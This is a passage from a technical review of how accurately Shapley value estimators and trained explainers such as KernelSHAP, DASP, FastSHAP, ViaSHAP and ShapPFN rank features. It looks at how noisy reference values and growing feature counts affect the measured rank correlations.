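No comparison across these datasets isolates the effect of the number of features. The 16-feature games include neural networks, but the 30-feature games use only tree models, whose interactions are simpler. This could make the larger games easier than they would be with a neural network, and so hide a decline in accuracy.

The share of coalitions evaluated also falls as the number of features grows, even when the number of evaluations per feature stays about the same. At about 100 evaluations per feature, the OddSHAP benchmark covered 9% of all coalitions for DistilBERT, 3% for ViT16, and practically none for Crime. The PolySHAP benchmark used up to 20,000 evaluations, enough to cover every coalition in games with up to 14 features. Consistent estimators that avoid repeated coalitions become exact once they have evaluated every coalition,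 which is impossible in the larger games. Accuracy in the small games may therefore partly reflect the larger share of coalitions evaluated.

How RegressionMSR compares with other estimators can change a lot even when the number of features stays the same. IL60 and CG60 both have 60 features, and the OddSHAP benchmark used 5,521 evaluations for each. LeverageSHAP's error was almost the same on both, but RegressionMSR did better than LeverageSHAP on IL60 and worse on CG60. On Cancer, which has 30 features, RegressionMSR's error was about a sixth of paired KernelSHAP's in the PolySHAP benchmark and nine times LeverageSHAP's in the OddSHAP benchmark. The two Cancer comparisons drew coalitions in the same way but differed in the tree models, the rule for absent features, the budget and the trees inside RegressionMSR.

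Tree models allow a more controlled test. Under the marginal rule, a feature drops out of the game if every background row has the same value for it as the explained input. TreeSHAP still gives exact values for the remaining features. Researchers could explain the same predictions of one model with 10, 20, 50 and 101 active features, using several budgets for each, and report the Spearman correlation with the exact values. They would also need to report how strongly the remaining features interact and how far apart their Shapley values are, since removing features can change both.

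## Images and long sequences, where the reference is itself an estimate

A neural network that reads images or long texts has hundreds of inputs and lacks the structure that makes exact Shapley values fast to compute for decision trees. Researchers therefore run a sampling estimator for much longer than any user would and treat the converged result as the true values. Errors in this reference lower the measured rank correlation of the methods tested against it, so even a perfect method would score below 1.

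### How good a converged reference is

To make a converged reference, researchers keep sampling until the standard errors are small enough. Covert and Lee's rule, for instance, limits the largest standard error to a fraction $t$ of the range of the estimates, and they suggest $t = 0.01$. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) estimates the standard errors by bootstrapping, or recomputing the values from random resamples of the coalitions. It applies the rule to the median across the explained inputs, so up to half of them can miss the threshold.

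The choice of $t$ strongly affects how closely the reference matches the exact values. If 200 Shapley values are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and the lowest is about 5.5 standard deviations. If every feature also has the largest error that the rule allows, noise makes up 0.3% of the variance of the reference at $t = 0.01$ and 30% at $t = 0.1$. The correlation between the reference and the exact values falls from above 0.99 to 0.84.

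Now suppose that an estimate and a reference each have a correlation of 0.9 with the exact values, and that their errors are independent. All that the two lists have in common is the exact values, so the correlations multiply:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

If the reference has a correlation of 0.9 with the exact Shapley values, an estimate that also has a correlation of 0.9 with them will appear to score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An estimate with no error would score 0.9, the maximum possible with this reference. Multiplying the correlations is exact for Pearson and close for Spearman if the values are roughly normal.

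Researchers can measure the ceiling by computing the reference twice with independent samples and taking the square root of the correlation between the two results. If the two references correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. Dividing a method's measured correlation by the ceiling estimates its correlation with the exact values.

This check fails if the two runs share samples, because they then share errors too. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the two lists would correlate at 0.96, although each would still correlate with the truth at 0.9. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) shares samples in a data valuation experiment where the players are 500 training examples. It compares the Shapley values of a game with those of a simplified version, using the same 300 random orders for both, and the Spearman correlations range from 0.93 to 0.99. Sharing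 the orders is sensible there because the noise largely cancels, leaving the effect of the simplification. But we can't infer from a correlation of 0.99 that 300 orders are enough to rank the 500 examples correctly.

Comparing repeated long runs of one estimator also doesn't reveal bias. An estimator that ignores all interactions among three or more features can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. Comparing two differently designed estimators is more informative, since they are less likely to have the same bias.

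Many papers call the converged values ground truth. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) does so for KernelSHAP values on 25 datasets and uses the Spearman correlation to compare four versions of a network that outputs Shapley values. Independent noise in the reference would make all four scores too low by about the same factor, so it probably wouldn't change which version scores highest.

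### DASP: 18, 200 and 784 features

Ancona and colleagues tested their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), on three networks of increasing size. DASP replaces sampling with a calculation about random coalitions. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a random coalition of size $k$, averaged again over all sizes from 0 to $d-1$. For each size, DASP works out the network's expected output with and without the feature:

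1. Describe the input to each unit in the first layer by a mean and a variance, taken over all coalitions of size $k$.
2. Pass the mean and variance through each later layer with formulas that assume a normal distribution.
3. Read off the expected output, and subtract the value without the feature from the value with it.

If the weighted inputs of a unit have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across $N$ features, the sum over a random coalition of size $k$ has mean $k\mu$ and variance $k\sigma^2(N-k)/(N-1)$. For example, suppose a unit has four features with weighted inputs 4, 2, 0 and -2, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For coalitions of two features, the sum has mean 2 and variance 6.67. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives an expected output of 2.32, while the exact average over all six pairs is 2.33.

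Using every coalition size takes about $d^2$ passes through the network, or some 615,000 for 784 features. Ancona and colleagues found that a few evenly spaced sizes were enough, and ten sizes would need only 7,840 passes. The error that remains when every size is used is systematic, because it comes from the normal approximations, and more computation cannot remove it. Sampling must therefore eventually become more accurate than DASP, and the experiments measured how long that takes.

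| | Parkinson's score | DNA sequences | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 18 measurements | 200 positions | 784 pixels |
| Inputs explained | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Reference | Exact, by enumeration | Sampling, about 800,000 iterations per input | Sampling, 6 million evaluations |
| Time for the reference | Not reported | About 45 minutes | About 4 hours |

On the Parkinson's network, DASP came closer to the exact values than the gradient methods and other fast approximations, even when it used few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations to do better than DASP.

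The DNA network detects short patterns such as GATAA in a string of 200 letters. Among the methods that work backwards through the network, a combination of rules from DeepLIFT did best. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and its designers had recommended that combination for this task. Only DASP and the sampling methods did better overall, and KernelSHAP needed far more evaluations than DASP to reach the same rank correlation.

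On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DASP again led the fast methods by a wide margin, and both sampling methods needed many more evaluations to match it. Here KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling. Ancona and colleagues suspect this is because KernelSHAP assumes linearity, which may suit complex networks less well. That could make its estimates noisier, but they would still converge to the exact values because the team ran KernelSHAP without the regularisation that introduces bias.

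Background pixels are another possible cause. If black and the baseline are both coded as zero, removing a black pixel doesn't change the input, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. Permutation sampling gives such a pixel zero in every order, while KernelSHAP's regression gives it a small random value until the sample is large. Most of an MNIST image is black, so those random values would break hundreds of ties and lower the Spearman correlation.

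The quality of the MNIST reference depends on whether the 6 million evaluations were for each image or for all 50. The running times suggest they were for each image, which implies about 21,000 evaluations per second, close to the 15,000 for DNA. Each pixel would then have had about 7,700 random orders, compared with about 150 if the evaluations were shared across all 50 images. If contributions vary ten times as much between orders as Shapley values do between pixels, the attenuation formula for sampling error gives a correlation between the reference and the true values of 0.99 with 7,700 orders and 0.78 with 150.

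In the three experiments, the methods ranked in largely the same order on the larger problems as on the one with exact Shapley values. The experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of features, because the type of network and the kind of reference also change.

### ViT Shapley: 196 patches

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee tested a trained explainer called ViT Shapley on 100 photographs from ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised classes. Each photograph has 196 patches. They fine-tuned the classifier to cope with missing patches, then removed patches by blocking the network's attention to them. The Shapley values therefore describe the fine-tuned classifier rather than the original one.

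The reference was KernelSHAP with paired sampling, run until it met Covert and Lee's rule at the looser threshold of $t = 0.1$. This took 30 minutes to two hours per image, or roughly 300,000 to 1,200,000 evaluations. The explainer reached a correlation of nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to be as accurate, and paired sampling reduced this to about 40,000.

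Those 120,000 evaluations amount to about 600 per patch, and many tabular games would reach the same correlation with far fewer. A likely reason is that the patches are redundant. The fine-tuned classifier's average confidence in the correct class stayed at 0.95 as the researchers removed patches in random order, so it can recognise most objects from a handful of patches. In any one order, the first few patches added therefore get almost all the credit. A patch's contribution varies enormously from one order to the next, while average contributions differ little between patches.

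Most of the gap between 0.8 and 1 is probably the explainer's own error rather than error in the reference, at least for the correct class. KernelSHAP's error variance is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so if 40,000 paired evaluations give a correlation of 0.8 with the reference, a reference made with 300,000 to 1,200,000 should have a correlation of about 0.97 to 0.99 with the exact values. Even if the shorter estimates were the opening stretch of the same runs, the lower figure would fall only to 0.96. The threshold alone could not show this, because it would allow a ceiling on the correlation as low as about 0.84, which would make the explainer nearly perfect. Two independent reference runs on a few images would have settled the question.

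### A 25-sample reference for text

Yang and colleagues reported how well two reference runs agree. They explained a version of the language model BERT on two tasks: classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another in pairs from the MNLI dataset. The features were tokens (words or pieces of words), and a padding symbol replaced the absent ones. They computed the reference values by permutation sampling with 25 random orders per text. They then trained an explainer on such values and tested it on new texts, where its Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.61 for Yelp and 0.42 for MNLI.

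Two runs of the reference had a correlation of 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. Yang and colleagues present these numbers as an upper bound for the other methods, but the square-root rule puts the ceilings higher, at 0.92 and 0.87. Dividing the explainer's correlation by these ceilings raises it to about 0.67 on Yelp and 0.48 on MNLI, so the explainer would still have ranked many tokens wrongly against a perfect reference. Noise in the reference accounts for about a seventh of the gap between the explainer's uncorrected correlation and 1 on Yelp, and about a ninth on MNLI.

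They also ran KernelSHAP, which allows a check for bias. If KernelSHAP and permutation sampling both scatter around the same values, the correlation between them should be the square root of the product of their self-agreements. In the table below, self-agreement is the average Spearman correlation between two KernelSHAP runs with different random seeds.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP samples | Self-agreement | Predicted correlation with the reference | Measured |
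|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 200 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Yelp | 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| MNLI | 200 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| MNLI | 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MNLI | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With 2,000 or more samples, the measured correlations are within 0.05 of the predictions, so a large bias in the reference is unlikely. With 200 samples, they are well below the predictions. KernelSHAP runs that short may share errors, or the rule may not hold when rankings are so noisy.

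A reference accurate enough to raise the ceiling on rank correlation to 0.99 would need about 235 random orders on Yelp and 410 on MNLI. At the speed of the original runs, computing it would take roughly half an hour per text.

Agreement between runs also falls as texts get longer, and the drop is already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a long text contains more words and phrases that can strongly affect the label than a fixed number of samples can cover. Yelp reviews tend to be longer than MNLI pairs, and with 8,000 KernelSHAP samples, runs agree less on Yelp. With 25 random orders they agree more on Yelp, probably because each order evaluates the model once per token, so longer texts get a larger budget. Agreement with a fixed-budget KernelSHAP reference could therefore decline with length even if the method under test were equally accurate on all texts.

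### When the reference is noisier than the method

In a more recent image study, the reference is so noisy that a trained model matches it better than KernelSHAP does with twice as many samples as the reference. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to output attributions for 49 patches along with its prediction. They then added the resulting change in parameters to classifiers for ten other datasets, which gave those classifiers the same ability. The reference was KernelSHAP with 500 samples per image, or about ten per patch.

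The transferred model had an average Kendall correlation of 0.200 with this reference, while a separate KernelSHAP run with 1,000 samples had only 0.134. Yoshikawa and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling noise in the reference, which a trained model may average out over many images. If values and errors are normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of 0.134 between runs of 500 and 1,000 samples implies that the reference has a Pearson correlation of only about 0.4 with the exact values. The exact values would then have a Kendall correlation of only about 0.26 with the reference. Compared with 0.26, 0.200 is a fairly good result, although these conversions are rough and the scores are averages over ten very different datasets.

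The result reverses for the single most important patch. With more than about 300 samples, KernelSHAP matches the reference's top patch more often than the transferred model does, presumably because the top value stands out from the noise.

A control experiment by Yoshikawa and colleagues weakens the case for rank correlation here, because it shows that a modest correlation with a noisy reference can arise with little information about the particular image. They repeated the training after shuffling the reference attributions, so that each image was paired with another image's attributions. On a slightly different set of ten datasets, the resulting model still reached a Kendall correlation of 0.190, compared with 0.204 for the properly trained model and -0.147 for the classifier without the added parameters. Most of the improvement in rank agreement therefore came from patterns common to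 images in general, perhaps a preference for the places where objects usually appear. Shuffling had a larger effect on agreement about the top patch, which kept only 57% of its improvement.

### HarsanyiNet: exact values by design

Another way round the problem is to build an image network whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, did so with the decomposition of a value function into simple games, one for each group of features. The weight $I(S)$ of group $S$ is its Harsanyi interaction, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The members of a group share its weight equally:

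$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

An ordinary network can have up to $2^d$ such interactions, and finding them all is as hard as enumeration. In HarsanyiNet, each hidden unit represents one group of inputs and is active only if all of them are present. Inputs outside the group do not affect it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units, so the Shapley values can be computed after a single forward pass by dividing each unit's contribution equally among its inputs. If a unit that responds to an eye, a nose and a mouth adds 0.9 to the score for "face", each of the three gets 0.3.

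The network classified 99.2% of MNIST digits and 89.3% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, and its Shapley values were accurate to about seven decimal places. An earlier design, Shallow ShapNet, was equally exact but classified only 40% of MNIST and 20% of CIFAR-10 correctly, because it allows interactions among only a few inputs.

HarsanyiNet gives exact values only for a model built and trained in this way, so it cannot be used to explain an existing network. The values hold only for the baseline built into the network, which Chen, Lou and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. The players are locations in a grid of features that an ordinary convolutional layer computes from the image, rather than individual pixels. The main CIFAR-10 network has 256 of these locations. Each one draws on a patch of neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring patches can overlap, so removing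 a location is different from blanking out part of the image.

The numerical check on images was also narrower than the claim. Chen, Lou and colleagues picked 12 locations at random from the foreground of an image, kept all other locations present, and enumerated the 4,096 coalitions of those 12. For full images, they compared attribution maps by eye with estimates from 20,000 masked images. The proof covers the full game, so the check mainly served to confirm that the implementation was correct.

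HarsanyiNet may be most useful as a test bed for estimated references. Above 16 players, the exact benchmarks rely on tree models, but HarsanyiNet provides exact values for a neural network with a couple of hundred players. Researchers could apply a stopping rule such as $t = 0.1$ to it and measure how far the converged reference is from the exact values. The results might not carry over to ordinary networks, whose interactions could be harder to sample.

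### Pixels, patches and superpixels

For most networks, the only way to get an exact reference is to merge pixels into a few large groups. *ShapleyOG* (November 2026) tests its estimation method on tabular games with up to 111 players, but its image and text games have only 14 to 16. One of the tested budgets, 8,192 evaluations, covers half of all coalitions of 14 players. Results from such games are weak evidence of how an estimator performs on 196 patches, where it can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

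Merging features also creates a different game. In the A, B, C example, where A and B substitute for each other, C ranks first with 0.4 and the other two get 0.3 each. Merging A and B gives a single feature worth 0.6, and C drops to second. The merged game is also much easier to estimate. The only interaction was between A and B, so the merged game has none, and a single random order gives its exact values. Patches of the same object are often redundant in this way, so a method may score much better on 16 large cells than on 196 small patches of the same image.

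We also can't always recover the values of large groups by adding up those of small ones. Suppose a network adds 0.9 to the score for "dog" only when the left ear, the right ear and the nose are all visible. With three separate patches, each gets 0.3, so the ears together get 0.6. If one superpixel covers both ears, the ears and the nose get 0.45 each. Both sets of values are exact, but they come from games with different players. Summed patch values can therefore differ from exact superpixel values even when the patch values contain no estimation error.

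The size of the groups also affects the scores. Two random choices of ten patches out of 49 share two patches on average, but with 256 patches the average is 0.4. Yoshikawa and colleagues note that this lower chance level may partly explain the lower scores of their larger network, which has 256 patches. They also switched the reference to Grad-CAM, a gradient method, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Very small units, such as the black pixels in MNIST, produce ties and near-ties whose order can dominate a Spearman correlation.

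Superpixel outlines also depend on the image and the segmentation algorithm. A different algorithm gives different players, and so a different exact ranking.

For language models, the units can be anything from tokens to whole documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) estimates how much each retrieved source contributes to an answer written by a search engine. With sources as the units, it can compare fast methods with Shapley values computed from all coalitions. On two sets of questions that require combining several sources, its own method had a strong Kendall correlation with these values, and KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match it. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, the correlation was only moderate, and KernelSHAP needed four times as many tokens.

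These scores measure how well a method ranks sources, so they are not evidence that it could rank the words within a source. Even a full enumeration may be noisy here, because a language model scores the quality of the answer for each coalition. If the model gives the same answer different scores when run again, two full enumerations will disagree, so a repeat run is as necessary as it is for a sampled reference.

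## Explainers trained to output Shapley values

A sampling estimator gets closer to the exact Shapley values as its budget grows, but a trained explainer has no per-input budget to increase, so its errors stay the same until someone retrains it. Those errors depend on the amount of training data, the network's flexibility, and the loss function used to train it. Running the explainer twice gives the same numbers, so the repeat-run check for sampled references can't reveal these errors. More features can still lower the rank correlation, because the network has to learn more outputs from the same number of training inputs.

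### Learning Shapley values without seeing any

The most direct way to train an explainer is on thousands of inputs with known Shapley values, but these are expensive to compute. FastSHAP avoids them by training on the squared gap that KernelSHAP minimises. If $\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the attribution that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to feature $i$ of input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

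Here $x$ comes from the training data and $S$ is a random coalition, drawn with the same probabilities as in KernelSHAP. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the classes. Before computing the gap, FastSHAP adds the same amount to each attribution so that they sum to $v_x(N)-v_x(\emptyset)$.

For any input, the average gap over all coalitions is smallest at the exact Shapley values. A single coalition gives a noisy target, but the noise averages out over many training steps. The network also applies what it learns from one input to similar inputs, which KernelSHAP cannot do.

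Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer trained with enough data, perfect optimisation and a sufficiently flexible network would output exact Shapley values, but no real explainer fully meets these conditions.

The loss is a poor measure of how close an explainer's outputs are to the exact Shapley values. In the A, B, C game, even a perfect explainer has a loss of 0.06 because A and B interact, whereas in a game without interactions the same loss would come entirely from the explainer's errors. Developers therefore still need reference Shapley values for testing, even though they can train without them.

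### FastSHAP on 12 to 96 features

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets: census records (12 features), a bank's marketing campaign (17), online news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96). They ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get reference values, then measured the distance between these and FastSHAP's estimates. They did not measure rank agreement.

To match FastSHAP's single pass on the census, news and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations, or 250 to 1,000 with paired sampling. Permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000, and a variance-reduced version needed 200 to 500. On the marketing data, the samplers needed between 200 and nearly 1,000, whether the value function used the baseline rule, the marginal rule or a network trained to handle missing features.

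The saving in time is large by these numbers, but the standard of accuracy is modest for the wider datasets. With 96 features, permutation sampling completes only about ten random orders in 1,000 evaluations, and it can still misrank many of the features with smaller Shapley values.

Distance can also improve while the ranking stays the same. The adjustment that makes the attributions add up correctly changes them all by the same amount, so applying it to a finished explanation cannot change the order of the signed values. It also never moves the estimates farther from the exact values. On the census data, applying it only after training reduced the mean distance from 0.050 to 0.041. Using it during training as well reduced the distance to 0.023, and the rankings could have improved too because the network had changed.

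### FF-SHAP: computed targets and a different loss

Alkhatib and Boström, in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, scored a trained explainer by Spearman correlation. They argue that distance can favour an estimate just because its values are small. If the true values are (0.15, 0.20, 0.10), the estimate (0.01, -0.01, 0.00) is closer to them than (0.30, 0.45, 0.20) is, although only the latter ranks the features correctly. They also saw this problem on one dataset, where KernelSHAP's estimates shrank as it ran longer and their distance from FastSHAP's output fell, but the rank correlation between the two did not rise.

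Unlike FastSHAP, FF-SHAP trains on converged KernelSHAP values, uses one minus the cosine similarity as its loss, and receives the model's prediction as an extra input. In tests on ten datasets with boosted trees as the models, FF-SHAP had the higher Spearman correlation on every dataset, averaging 0.74 against FastSHAP's 0.60. With only 15% of the training data, FF-SHAP still averaged 0.68, but the difference from FastSHAP was no longer statistically significant.

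The largest gain was on MC1, a dataset of software defects with 38 features, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.72. Almost all of this gain came from the cosine loss. When Alkhatib and Boström trained FF-SHAP on the same computed values with a squared-error loss, the correlation reached only 0.21.

A likely explanation is that a few inputs on MC1 have much larger Shapley values than the rest. Squared error then depends mostly on the errors on those inputs, while cosine similarity weights every input equally. However, the cosine loss ignores scale, so the explainer does not learn from it how large the attributions should be.

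### ViaSHAP: predictions made from Shapley values

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* removes the separate explainer. Its method, ViaSHAP, trains one network to output an attribution for each feature and class, and sums each class's attributions to make the prediction. A link function can turn these sums into probabilities. The training loss is an ordinary prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the FastSHAP loss. The value function follows the baseline rule, so the network runs on an input with some features replaced by their averages, and the result should equal the sum of the remaining features' attributions.

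ViaSHAP uses one set of parameters for both the model and the attributions, so training can reduce the Shapley part of the loss either by making the attributions more accurate or by making the model more additive, which makes its Shapley values easier to learn. The proof that a perfectly trained ViaSHAP gives exact Shapley values assumes that this part of the loss reaches zero, which is possible only for a model without interactions. Because training may have made the models easier to explain, ViaSHAP's scores may reflect an advantage that an explainer for an existing model does not have.

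The tests covered 25 datasets with 5 to 220 features. The reference values came from unbiased KernelSHAP run to convergence. The main version was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. With the default settings, which include a link function, its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the reference values. Without the link function, the averages rose to 0.95 and 0.87.

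The version without a link is the cleaner test because the link can put the learned values on a different scale from the reference. A non-linear link can also change the ranking, since the Shapley values of a probability are not just a rescaled version of the Shapley values of the underlying score. The table lists the results for each dataset in order of the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Spearman, with link | Spearman, no link | Cosine, no link |
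|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla4 | 5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Phonemes | 5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Pollen | 5 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Abalone | 8 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Electricity | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Magic Telescope | 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ada Prior | 14 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Adult | 14 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| LHC Identify Jet | 16 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
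| House 16H | 16 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Elevators | 18 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Telco Customer Churn | 19 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Microaggregation2 | 20 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| JM1 | 21 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Heloc | 22 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Helena | 27 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Higgs | 28 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Fars | 29 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Bank32nh | 32 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
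| Satellite | 36 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| PC2 | 36 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| MC1 | 38 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| First-order theorem proving | 51 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Jannis | 54 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

(For Fars without a link, *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* lists both 0.88 and 0.85. The first appears to be a copy of the Heloc result, so the table uses the second.)

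### Rank agreement falls as features are added

Without a link function, the rank correlation between a dataset's number of features and its Spearman score is -0.83. The average score is 0.96 for datasets with up to 10 features, 0.94 for 14 to 22, 0.82 for 27 to 38, and 0.61 for the three datasets with more than 50. With the default link, the correlation is weaker, at -0.55, partly because Pollen and Abalone score poorly despite having few features.

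FastSHAP shows a similar pattern when it explains the same ViaSHAP models. Its scores have a correlation of -0.70 with the number of features, and their average falls from 0.93 on the datasets with up to 10 features to 0.51 on the three with the most features. ViaSHAP had the higher Spearman correlation on 21 of the 25 datasets.

Much of the decline in rank correlation up to 38 features seems to come from small attributions being in the wrong order. Between 27 and 38 features, ViaSHAP's average cosine similarity is 0.96, although its Spearman correlation is only 0.82. On Fars, the cosine similarity is almost perfect. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the large attributions, so those must be close to correct. Above 50 features, average cosine similarity drops to 0.79, so the large attributions are also less accurate.

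The datasets also differ in their number of classes, and each class needs its own set of attributions. The three datasets with the most features all have more than two classes. For Indian Pines, the network has to output 1,760 numbers per input after training on only 5,852 examples. Helena has 27 features but 100 classes, which may be why it scores so much lower than Higgs, which has 28 features and two classes. However, the trend is nearly as strong among the 18 two-class datasets, at -0.79, so extra classes cannot explain all of it. None of those 18 datasets has more than 38 features, so the evidence above that range is much weaker.

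Noise in the reference Shapley values could also change the order of the small ones, which would lower the measured correlation on datasets with many features even if the explainer is no less accurate.

The type of network matters a great deal on datasets with many features. On Indian Pines with the default link, the main version scored 0.70, while three alternatives with the same loss scored between 0.06 and 0.18. Each network is also the model being explained, so the four scores come from different games. Still, a low score on a wide dataset may reflect the choice of network as much as the number of features.

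### More coalitions help less than a better loss weight

ViaSHAP's closest equivalent to a sampling budget is the number of coalitions drawn for each training example. Varying it from 1 to 128 had little effect on the predictions or the rank correlation. One coalition per example can be enough because training repeats each example many times with new coalitions, and the network also learns from similar examples. In FastSHAP's tests, by contrast, more coalitions per input generally reduced the distance to the reference on all four datasets, and paired sampling reduced it further.

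Raising $\beta$, the weight on the Shapley loss, improved ViaSHAP's attributions much more, and predictive performance barely fell until $\beta$ reached about 200. Above that, the network failed to learn properly.

The value function had an even larger effect. In a test on 14 of the datasets, the average Spearman correlation was 0.87 with the baseline rule but only 0.52 with the marginal rule, which averaged over 128 background rows. On Helena and Indian Pines, it was about zero. The marginal rule can be learned, since FastSHAP had worked with both rules on the marketing data. But ViaSHAP's networks also predicted worse when trained with the marginal rule, which suggests that learning the model and its marginal Shapley values together is the harder task.

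### The image experiment

ViaSHAP also worked as an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Its explanations were tested there without reference Shapley values, by measuring classification accuracy after keeping or removing the half of the image that the attributions ranked highest. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, removing that half reduced accuracy to 0.55 with ViaSHAP's attributions and to 0.78 with FastSHAP's. Keeping only that half gave accuracies of 1.00 and 0.98, respectively.

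*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* interprets this result as evidence that ViaSHAP's Shapley values are more accurate. The results show that ViaSHAP was better at finding regions the classifier needed, but an attribution can identify those regions without matching the Shapley values or their order. The ViT Shapley result of nearly 0.8 on 196 patches is more direct evidence of rank agreement on images.

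### Tabular foundation models

FastSHAP and ViaSHAP have to be trained again for every new dataset. A tabular foundation model instead learns in advance from a huge number of artificial datasets. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows as context and makes predictions without further training.

In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) added ViaSHAP's approach to a tabular foundation model. Their model, ShapPFN, outputs a base value and a contribution for each feature that add up to the score behind its prediction. They trained it on 256,000 artificial datasets with two to five features each. Its Shapley loss uses the marginal rule, which fills in absent features from randomly chosen rows.

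On 14 real datasets, with 50 test inputs each, ShapPFN's attributions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.954 with KernelSHAP's. An explanation run took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Without the Shapley loss, the same network had a Spearman correlation of 0.687, but its $R^2$ was 0.18, compared with 0.96 for the full version. A design that adds up contributions therefore ranks features roughly correctly by itself, and the loss makes the values accurate.

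Sena and Azevedo used eight of the 14 datasets to tune the model, but this does not seem to have inflated the result. The average correlation on the other six was slightly higher, at 0.97.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, attempted the harder task of estimating Shapley values without access to the model. ExplainerPFN receives only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. The researchers trained it on artificial datasets for which they had fitted small neural networks and computed the networks' Shapley values, exactly when there were few features and by sampling otherwise.

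No method can fully solve this problem, because the predictions do not determine the Shapley values. Suppose a table has two identical columns. A model that uses only the first makes the same predictions on every row as one that uses only the second, but the baseline and marginal rules assign all the credit to whichever column the model uses. ExplainerPFN can at best output an average of the Shapley values over the models that could have produced the predictions. A low correlation may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor learning.

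Across 11 real datasets with random forests as the hidden models, ExplainerPFN's Spearman correlation averaged 0.45, ranging from 0.12 on German credit data to 0.92 on banknote data. For neural networks, the average was 0.34, and the correlation was negative on one dataset. For comparison, Fonseca and Stoyanovich gave another foundation model a few example explanations from the hidden model. The other foundation model needed about eight examples to match ExplainerPFN's average for random forests and about four for neural networks.

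### High scores on datasets with few features

Sena and Azevedo tested ShapPFN's predictive accuracy on 45 datasets with up to 76 features, but its score of 0.954 covers only the 14 datasets with 4 to 10 features. They excluded the other 31, which all have more than ten features, from the comparison because KernelSHAP was too slow on them.

ViaSHAP's results show how misleading it can be to test only on datasets with few features. Without a link function, its average Spearman correlation was 0.96 on the six datasets with ten or fewer features, almost the same as ShapPFN's, but only 0.61 on datasets with more than 50. ShapPFN might do better on wide tables, but its pretraining included at most five features, so a 76-feature table is much further from its pretraining data than a small table is.

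The 14 datasets are too few, and their range of feature counts too narrow, to establish a trend. ShapPFN's scores have a correlation of -0.42 with the number of features, which could easily be chance. Average scores also mean different things at each end of that range. Swapping two neighbouring features lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.2 when there are four features, but by only 0.012 when there are ten. The score of 0.924 on the banknote dataset, which has four features, could mean that more than a third of the rankings contain such a swap.

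A small test on wider data looks feasible. KernelSHAP took about 23 seconds per explanation on ShapPFN's ten-feature dataset, which has 1,024 coalitions. Using 6,000 evaluations for a table with 60 features would take roughly six times as long, plus any extra time each evaluation needs on the wider table. Ten explanations might take between half an hour and a few hours. The resulting reference values would contain sampling error, but comparing two independent runs could give an estimate of its size.

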